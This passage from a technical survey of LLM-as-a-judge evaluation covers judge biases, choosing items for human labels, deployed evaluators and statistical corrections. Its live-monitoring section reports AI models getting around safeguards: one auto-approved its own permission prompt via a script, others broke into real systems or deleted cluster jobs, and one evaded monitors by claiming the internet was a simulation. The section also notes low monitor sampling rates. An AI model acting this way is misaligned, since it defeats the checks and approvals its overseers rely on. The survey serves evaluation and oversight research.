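Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the key factor, because errors remain above the original level after cutting. But cutting removes most of the increase. Cutting also damages an answer, so the last row is probably the fairer comparison. It leaves 3.3 and 6.2 points for everything except length. A neutral rewrite by the same teacher would be a useful further control.

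*A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (Soumik) used 375 controlled pairs to compare several biases in five judges. Style had the largest effect, with bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. Scores for answer order were at most 0.04. Length had no consistent effect. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (+0.24 to +0.44), GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12).

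An edit shows what the judge responds to, but not whether people respond the same way. If people also prefer the formatted version, the judge's preference doesn't diverge from theirs. Judges probably do overvalue formatting, because the Chatbot Arena regression, which included human verdicts, also found that they overvalue bold text. For length, only human labels on the edited pairs could show whether judges and people differ.

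### The attributes judges put first

Two judges may also see the same differences between answers and rank their importance differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, published in September, separated the two. They asked 21 judges which answer was better in each of 50,013 pairs, and also which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then predicted each judge's overall choices from its attribute verdicts:

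P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, σ converts the total into a probability, and the weights w measure how strongly each attribute is associated with the judge's choices.

Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The judges' attribute weights differed more, with an average correlation of 0.61 between judges, although each judge's weights were very similar when estimated from different halves of the data. Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

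The high agreement on attributes is partly due to selection, because it excludes comparisons where a judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, and two judges that did so especially often. Agreement is also lowest on the attributes that matter most. Judges that chose different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on the correctness of the final answer, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Different priorities cannot explain these disagreements, because they concern facts.

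A judge's priorities can be wrong only relative to a set of labels, and different datasets' labels reflect different priorities. Among the study's datasets, longer answers tend to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K. When Cao and colleagues fitted the weights to each dataset's labels instead of to the judge's choices, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the divergence therefore came from the judges' priorities, and much of the rest may come from the attribute verdicts or the labels.

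A judge may not apply the priorities in its written rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring how much of a judge's overall verdict can be explained by its rubric scores. A large unexplained part suggests that something outside the rubric influences the verdict.

### Where to spend human labels

Human labels are usually the main cost of an audit, and every way of choosing items for them misses something.

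A random sample reflects how often each kind of item occurs, so it contains few items of any rare kind. For example, if 5% of a chatbot's answers concern refunds, a random sample of 300 answers would include about 15 of them.

Reviewing verdicts near the cut-off finds many disagreements, but they may not be mistakes. *AuthTrace* (2026) scored answers from 0 to 3 and found that the judge and the annotator differed mainly over whether partly correct answers deserved a 1 or a 2, a boundary it calls inherently subjective. This method also misses bad answers that the judge confidently gives top marks, because those scores are far from the cut-off.

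Auditors can look for errors where AI judges disagree, but this misses the errors that all the judges share. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) shows that agreement between judges can't substitute for human labels. In one of its tests, people flagged 76 clusters of text as possible disinformation narratives missing from an existing list. Eight AI judges (two models with four personas each) unanimously flagged only 12 of them. Looking for disagreement would catch any of the other 64 that split the judges, but not any that every judge failed to flag.

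A mixed sample avoids the worst gaps, provided that every item has some chance of selection. If πᵢ is that chance for item i, and eᵢ is 1 if the judge got the item wrong and 0 otherwise, then

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ eᵢ / πᵢ

where N is the number of items in the whole collection and the sum covers the labelled ones. In this invented example, an auditor labels one in five of the items that judges disagree about and one in 90 of the others:

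| | Items | Labelled | Errors found | Weight of each | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Judges agree | 9,000 | 100 | 4 | 90 | 360 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 64 | – | 660 |

The judge appears to err on 21% of items when the sample is unweighted, but the weighted estimate is 6.6%, with more than half of the errors on items where the judges agree. Reweighting could not have revealed those errors if the auditor had labelled only disputed items, because the other items would have had no chance of being selected.

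The mixed sample gives the auditor 64 errors to study for patterns, while 300 random labels would give about 20. But the mixed sample measures the overall error rate less precisely, with a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 1.4, because four errors that count 90 times each heavily influence the estimate. A sensible plan is to use a mixed sample to find suspicious slices, then check each slice with a random sample drawn from it.

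### When people revise their criteria

All of this assumes that the labels mean the same thing from the first item to the last, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that they may not. Practitioners who graded model outputs to build automatic evaluators needed criteria to grade by, but they also discovered and changed their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Later that year, Szymanski and colleagues compared the criteria that experts and lay users set before seeing outputs with those they set afterwards.

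Drift in raters' standards can make a judge appear to have a systematic error on one slice of the data when it doesn't. If a rater becomes stricter about unsupported claims after 100 answers, and the refund questions come first, the judge will look too strict on refunds. Showing the items in random order keeps the change from lining up with a topic, and having raters relabel some early items at the end shows how far their standards have moved. If a criterion has changed, the early labels need revision before they are compared with the judge's verdicts. The judge also needs the revised criterion, because otherwise the audit will count the raters' change as the judge's error.

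## Reports from evaluators in daily use

When a judge screens real traffic, people usually label only the items it flags, so they learn how many flags are false but not how many failures the judge misses. Failures are rare in a mature product, so false flags can easily outnumber correct ones.

### Twenty-one judges in a school product

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and student chatbots. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that the company uses to find responses that call for a change to the product. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's crisis, giving away too much of an answer or stopping mid-sentence. The judges check responses after users receive them and block nothing, so a false flag takes up an analyst's time but doesn't interrupt a student.

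Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and returned 140,000 fails. A second AI judge re-examined the fails and confirmed 6% of them. When a vendor upgraded one judge's model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. This was an extreme case of the version shifts described earlier.

The second judge may have missed real failures, so the 94% doesn't measure precision. To measure precision with human review, the team used 2,482 synthetic requests, written as difficult edge cases, with responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The original judges raised 4,002 flags on these. Fixed rules dismissed some flags, such as those where a judge's reasoning contradicted its verdict, and people assessed the rest. Only 24 flags were real, a precision of 0.6%.

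### Three changes

The team switched sixteen judges to *unanimous-fail panels* of three to five runs and left five judges on a single run. In a panel, the same model reads the same response with the same rubric each time, and the response goes to the analysts' main queue only if it fails every run. The panel stops at the first pass, so most acceptable responses need only one run.

The team also chose a model for each judge instead of using Sonnet 4.5 for all of them. It kept Sonnet for 12 judges, many of which assess tone, writing or teaching. It switched eight to GPT-5.4, which did better on mathematics and structure, and one to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

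Finally, the team softened most of the rubrics. The old rubric for flattery failed any response with three phrases of praise close together, including warm feedback that also corrected the student's work. The new one fails a response only if the flattery is obvious on a first reading and dominates the response. The count is now five phrases and serves only as supporting evidence. Ten of the 21 rubrics gained a rule to pass ambiguous cases, and six gained a rule that the failure must pervade the response. In 11, any item on a checklist could previously trigger a fail, but the judge now considers the whole response.

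On the same 2,482 cases, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among the flags | 24 | 43 |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Confirmed false flags fell by 99%. The number of real flags rose, either because the old judges had missed some failures or because the first audit, which relied partly on rules, had dismissed some real flags. Even if the audit wrongly dismissed 19 real flags, the old judges' precision would have been only 1.1%.

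Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, but they think the rubrics mattered most. With a single run, the reading-level judge went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none, so its improvement came entirely from the new rubric and model.

### What the remaining flags contain

The judges for shallow answers and AI-style writing raised 61% of the original flags, by the published rates, but account for only four of the final 88. Of those 88 flags, 43 are real failures, and 30 of these are truncated or malformed responses. The other 58 flags include 13 real failures, a precision of 22%.

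The 99% figure also excludes five judges that check whether responses follow instructions. The team could not reduce their flags enough to deploy them. Even their best versions would have added about 1,480 flags to the 88, though nobody has counted how many of the added flags would be false.

Precision on live traffic could be lower than 49%, because the test cases were designed to provoke failures. If failures were a tenth as common as in the tests and false flags were just as frequent, precision would be about 9%. False flags may also be rarer on ordinary requests, which would raise precision. The study doesn't report the judges' precision on live traffic after the changes.

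The team compared candidate set-ups on the same cases it used for the final results, so the judges will probably do somewhat worse on new cases. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges that look for missing facts in clinical notes, using both constructed and real notes. With the same decision rules, false alarms rose from the constructed notes to the real ones, 8.3-fold for one method, 7.1-fold for another and by 50% for the third. All three methods also detected at least about twice the share of verified omissions on the real notes. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions, because the search that had classed those notes as clean was incomplete.

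### Repeated runs and repeated mistakes

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses in a single run. If errors are independent across runs, the probability that three runs all flag a given acceptable response is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000.

But a judge that misunderstands its rubric may misread the same response every time. Say that 100 of the false flags come from responses that the judge always fails, and the other 100 from 200 borderline responses that it fails half the time. Three runs then leave

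100 + 200 × 0.5³ = 125

false flags. The table compares this mixed case with the two extremes:

| Judge's mistakes | One run | Three runs | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 0.08 | 0.00003 |
| Half from responses it always fails | 200 | 125 | 106 |
| All from responses it always fails | 200 | 200 | 200 |

MagicSchool's judges resemble the mixed case. Running them three times instead of once with the same rubric cut flags for student safety, bias and factual accuracy by about 40% on average, compared with 37.5% in the example.

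Requiring more runs to agree can also lose real failures. If the traffic contains 20 real failures and each run independently catches each of them 90% of the time, one run flags 18 on average, a panel of three that must all agree flags 14.6, and a panel of five flags 11.8. In the mixed case, precision rises from 8.3% with one run to 10.4% with three, then falls to 10.0% with five, because the last two runs remove a larger share of the correct flags than of the false ones.

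A panel of different models might repeat fewer mistakes, but MagicSchool decided such panels would be too complicated to maintain. The benefit may also be small. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

### The claim that no severe failure slipped through

To check that the more lenient judges still caught serious failures, the team assembled 570 synthetic responses with obvious failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. The final judges caught every failure. The original judges had missed some in eight of the 21 sets, and the original judge for mathematical errors had caught only 73%.

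This is good evidence that the judges still catch blatant failures after the changes. But the way the team selected cases and judges made a perfect score likely. It kept a case only if people and several AI judges agreed that it was a clear failure, and it rejected any set-up that missed a case in the most critical categories. The smaller sets are also weak evidence on their own, since a judge that catches 12 out of 12 failures could have a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

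Real failures can be harder to detect. In one of the edge cases, a student asking about schoolwork showed signs of distress, including mentioning a note they had written the night before, and the AI did not respond to the crisis. The team rejected the candidate judges that passed this response. Nobody has measured how often the deployed judges pass similar responses from real conversations.

The panels also make misses harder to trace. Split verdicts go on a lower-priority list, but a response that passes the first run never gets a split verdict. If a judge fails a borderline response half the time, a five-run panel flags it 3% of the time, lists it as split 47% of the time and records an ordinary pass the other 50%.

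As with agent runs, estimating how many failures an evaluator misses requires a random sample that includes unflagged items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that sends a random sample of each day's AI-labelled content to human reviewers. The sample must be large when failures are rare. If one unflagged response in 1,000 is a failure, reviewers must read about 3,000 unflagged responses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. MagicSchool previously included random real cases in its benchmark but dropped them, partly because they contained too few failures.

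### How many flags survive human review

Anthropic has published some counts of what happened after automatic flags. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models. The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 search those conversations for harmful biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the results:

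| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) | 378 |
| Other | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read the 62 others and 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

Some of the 1,197 flags may still be correct. A red-teamer who asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous produces the content Sonnet was screening for, so precision could be high for harmful content and close to zero for misuse. The review also relied on the source of most transcripts rather than on reading each one. Finding nothing in 30 random red-teaming transcripts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 concerning ones among the 378.

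Another search shows how rare the behavior a judge is looking for can be. After Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million would have raised about 9,200 false alarms. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because the search that selected the transcripts left it out, so a more accurate judge would not have helped.

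Appeals are another kind of human check. Anthropic uses Claude-based classifiers and human review to enforce its rules. Between January and June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be above 0.4%, because some wrongly banned users never appeal. It is probably below 11%, because wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal than others.

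### When the reviewer is wrong

Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for flaws in training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

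A study that took those reviewers' verdicts as correct would have underestimated the monitors' precision. The risk may be greatest where nearly all flags are false, since reviewers then have good reason to expect another false alarm. A second person could read a random sample of dismissed flags, without seeing the first verdict, to estimate how often reviewers dismiss correct flags.

### What live monitoring finds and misses

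Monitoring can reveal behaviour that pre-release tests miss. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that a 24-hour test before internal release missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only in monitored use. The test had too few long agent sessions, partly because the automated tester had trouble faking very long transcripts. Monitoring showed that an early version of the model, when blocked from starting another agent without permission checks, started one with the normal checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key automatically.

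The card reports that the automated pipeline flagged under 0.01% of completions as attempts to get around restrictions. Its section on this monitoring does not report how many of those flags people read or confirmed. A rate that low could come entirely from false flags, and any attempts the pipeline missed would make it an underestimate.

False flags can also distort comparisons between models. On a sample resembling user traffic, GPT-5.5 appeared to pretend to be human and give overconfident answers more often than an earlier model. OpenAI suspects the judge's false positive rate may differ between the models. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this possible but is waiting for OpenAI's investigation.

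Monitoring also depends on which traffic the judge receives. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's internal monitors check some kinds of traffic completely and sample others at 0.2% or less. A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a run contains ten suspicious calls and the monitor samples each independently at that rate, it has about a 2% chance of checking at least one. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted many jobs on a computing cluster, and staff found out only from the deletions.

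Checking every transcript would still not catch every incident. When Anthropic tried new offline monitors on the cybersecurity incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly reasoned that the real internet was a simulation, and the monitors accepted that reasoning.

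## Statistical correction and withheld verdicts

An AI judge that makes mistakes can still give a usable count if people have labelled enough answers to show how often it errs. A formula then corrects the count for the expected errors, much as anchor essays are used to correct a judge's average score. Human labels can also show which of the judge's verdicts are too doubtful to use.

### Inverting the measured rate

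A judge's measured rate m depends on the true rate p and on the judge's true and false positive rates, as derived earlier. Solving that formula for p gives

p = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The example judge with a cut-off of 1 has a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16. If it flags 22.7% of a model's answers as harmful, the corrected rate is (0.227 − 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.16), or about 10%.

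The formula corrects the judge's rate towards the rate the human labels would give, including any mistakes in those labels. If the panel misses one harmful answer in five, the corrected rate will be about 8% instead of 10%. Dividing by 0.68 also increases any random error in m by about half. In a small sample the result can be negative, and researchers then usually report zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it is

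p ± 1.96 × √[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + p² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / (TPR − FPR)

where n is the number of answers that only the judge scored, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of answers that people labelled harmless and harmful. The first term under the root is the uncertainty in the judge's count, and the other two are the uncertainty in its error rates.

Leaving out those two terms makes the result look far too precise. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 harmless and 100 harmful ones. The interval runs from 6% to 14% with only the first term, and from 0% to 19% with all the terms and the adjustments.

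Most of the extra width comes from the false positive rate, because most of the answers are harmless. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample and then dividing the remaining labels unequally between harmless and harmful answers. Their rule would give about 155 harmless and 45 harmful answers here, which reduces the margin from about 10 points to 9. But people can't always choose the mix. If 10% of answers are harmful, they have to read about 1,000 random answers to find 100 harmful ones.

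### When human labels alone are better

People could instead label 200 random answers and report the share that are harmful. At a true rate of 10%, that gives an interval of about 6% to 14%, much narrower than the corrected judge's. With many labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the inverted formula beats human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [p × TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR(1 − FPR)] / [p(1 − p)]

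A judge that is equally good at recognising harmful and harmless answers must therefore be right on more than 85.4% of each when half the answers are harmful. The requirement rises to about 93% when 10% of answers are harmful and 99% when 1% are. The example judge, at 84%, does not meet the requirement at any base rate.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. The Chatbot Arena labels are users' votes, so some of the judges' apparent errors there may be differences in preference.

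With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction still brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95 to 99% of the time. But those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to tell similar models apart.

### Testing a safety limit

Feng and colleagues use the same error rates to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Their test treats the model as unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. As described earlier, it converts the limit α into a limit on the judge's measured rate, α′, and subtracts a margin. At the 5% significance level, the model passes only if the judge's measured rate is below

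α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

For a 5% limit on harmful answers, the example judge's α′, the share of answers it would flag from a model exactly at the limit, is 19.3%. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 human labels each for harmful and harmless answers, the margin is 5.8 points, so a model passes only if the judge flags fewer than 13.5% of its answers. But the judge's false positive rate is 15.9%, so even a model that never gives a harmful answer would usually fail. Increasing the harmless labels to 1,000 raises the cut-off to 17.3%, and a model with a true harmful rate of about 2% would pass about half the time. A person who read 59 random answers and found none harmful could certify the model at the same significance level without a judge.

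A better judge can make the test worthwhile. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the test beats one that uses human labels alone, and when the true rate is exactly at the limit, their condition matches Lee and colleagues'. Experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety broadly confirmed the condition.

The protection against passing an unsafe model is approximate. The theorem allows some extra risk that shrinks as the samples grow, and Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may fail for very small labelled sets or rare failures. They also recommend using separate labels to choose the judge, because picking the one that looks best on the test labels would make unsafe models more likely to pass.

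The test would be much more powerful if the judge's error rates were known exactly. Feng and colleagues call this difference in power the "oracle gap". More labels narrow it, as does outside knowledge, such as a range within which the error rates must lie. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds both error rates into its estimate, and has a version for judges that are better on some kinds of output than others.

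### Correcting the average directly

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human one on a labelled sample, and adds that difference to the judge's average on everything else:

estimate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

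Suppose the judge flags 22.7% of 10,000 answers as harmful. People label 200 other randomly chosen answers and find 20 harmful, while the judge flags 46 of the same 200. The corrected estimate of the harmful share is 22.7% + (10% − 23%) = 9.7%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

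Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely those verdicts track the human labels. Here it is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 9.9%.

With 200 random human labels, 10,000 judge verdicts and a true rate of 10%, the approximate 95% margins are:

| Method | TPR 0.84, FPR 0.16 | TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
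| Inverted formula | ±7.5 | ±3.4 |
| PPI | ±5.3 | ±3.1 |
| PPI++ | ±3.6 | ±2.7 |

Theory predicts the order of the last three rows. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI is always more precise than the inverted formula, and that a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as the best possible estimator for yes-or-no labels. Feng and colleagues also found that tests based on PPI were usually more powerful than their own test, but they prefer theirs because it shows what kind of errors the judge makes.

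Reusing old labels can bias PPI when the share of harmful answers has changed, but the inverted formula stays accurate if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the team reuses its 200 labels a month later, when 30% of answers are harmful. With the same error rates, the judge now flags 36.3%. PPI subtracts the old difference of 13 points and gets about 23%, while the inverted formula correctly gives about 30%. Lee and colleagues found the same bias in simulations and chose the inverted formula for this reason.

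### When error rates do not carry over

The inverted formula makes it tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every new model, but those rates may change from one model to another. Suppose a new model writes more alarming but harmless answers, and the judge's false positive rate on them is 0.25 instead of 0.16. If 10% of the answers are harmful, the judge flags

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.84 × 0.10 = 31%

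and correcting this with the old rates gives (0.31 − 0.16) / 0.68, or about 22%. The estimate is more than twice the true rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which this reversed a comparison. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of its lead, with 95% intervals, were:

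| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Inverted formula, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Inverted formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Correcting with shared error rates was worse than not correcting. Both judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's. Mistral Large had a Youden's J (TPR − FPR) of 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma. The correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by J, so a low J magnifies it.

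PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead was about three times too large, possibly because of sampling error. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so an unrepresentative labelled sample shifts the estimate whichever judge is used.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one doesn't show that the correction is safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind, by 5.7 points with one judge and 8.9 with the other.

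J can also stay the same when both error rates change. If the example judge's FPR rises to 0.25 and its TPR to 0.93, J is still 0.68, but the correction turns a true rate of 10% into an estimate of about 23%. Comparing the two rates separately is safer, and labeling some answers from every model is safer still.

### A limit on label savings

If every new model needs its own labels, how many can a judge save? At most half, according to Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. They prove that for any unbiased method,

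effective number of labels ≤ actual number / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the human ones. If the judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model's answers are good, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The labels are then worth at most twice their number, however many verdicts the judge adds.

The reduction in labeling is often smaller. In the example with a base rate of 10%, 90% of the model's answers are fine and the judge is right 84% of the time. This gives a ρ² of 0.24, so 200 labels are equivalent to about 260. The better judge in the table above is right 95% of the time, so the limit of two doesn't apply, and 200 labels are equivalent to about 500. More generally, if the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the model, the limit is 2/ε.

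High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If 90% of answers are good and a judge approves 90% at random, it has no average bias and agrees with people 82% of the time. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good, so ρ is zero.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, the potential saving stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The judges and models are from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on how capable the judge is relative to the model it judges.

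The MMLU experiments are a hard case for judges because each judge had to answer the questions itself. Checking work can be much easier than doing it, for instance when a judge has a reference answer or can open the file that an agent claims to have saved. Dorner and colleagues accept that savings can be larger on such tasks. Sampling different kinds of question separately might also increase savings, but in their tests the savings rarely exceeded a factor of two even then.

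Later work has not overturned the limit. Chen and colleagues' result on PPI++ is consistent with it, since both papers find that a better formula cannot extract much more information from the same yes-or-no data. Lee and colleagues show on AlpacaEval that using a judge can somewhat reduce the number of human labels needed, which is also consistent with the limit.

Reusing old labels can avoid the limit, because the proof assumes that the judge's bias on each model is unknown until people label that model's answers. If the example judge's error rates were known exactly, 10,000 verdicts would give a margin of ±1.2 points, as precise as about 2,400 human labels. That saving depends on the same assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

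### Withholding doubtful verdicts

Corrected totals don't show which individual verdicts are wrong. For uses that need reliable individual verdicts, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method that accepts a judge's verdict only when its confidence is high enough. The method tries judges in order from cheap to strong, each with its own confidence cut-off, and gives no verdict on an item if no judge meets its cut-off.

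When asked how confident they are, judge models overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge up to five times, each time with a few examples of one person's preferences, and average the probabilities. With GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 points to 10.

The cut-off comes from labelled items. Starting with the highest confidence, the procedure lowers the cut-off step by step. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the rate at which people disagree with the accepted verdicts, and it stops before that limit exceeds the permitted rate. In this invented example, the team wants at least 90% agreement and accepts a 10% risk of choosing a cut-off that misses the target:

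| Cut-off | Labelled items accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 7.8% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 11.5% |

The team should use a cut-off of 0.8. At 0.7, the observed disagreement is still below 10%, but that could be due to chance. In tests on pairs of summaries with a target of 90%, choosing GPT-4's cut-off by the observed rate reached the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The full procedure, with 500 labels and three judges, reached it in 90.8% of splits.

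A stricter target means fewer verdicts. On the summaries, *Trust or Escalate* reports these averages:

| Target agreement | Items with a verdict |
|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 28.9% |

Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades that must judge every item gain little accuracy. This cascade achieves high agreement mainly by withholding verdicts on hard items, while its cheaper judges save money. People found those items harder too. On Chatbot Arena pairs, an average of 90% of raters sided with the majority on accepted items, compared with 82% on withheld ones.

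The guarantee assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the kind of items the judge will evaluate later. Jung and colleagues tested one violation by setting the cut-offs on answers from some chatbots and using them on answers from others. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, though it gave slightly fewer verdicts. However, all the answers came from the same website, so a new task or type of user could be a bigger change.

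It also covers only the average over accepted items, so it can hide poor results on a subset of them. A team that cares about one topic would need a separate cut-off, set using labels from that topic.

Dorner and colleagues warn that dropping withheld items from a model's score biases the evaluation if withholding is related to how well the model did. Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 70 of a model's 100 answers, of which 56 are good, and withholds verdicts on the other 30, of which 9 are good. The model's true score is 65%, but dropping the withheld answers raises it to 80%. People would have to label the withheld answers, or at least a random sample of them, to recover the true score.
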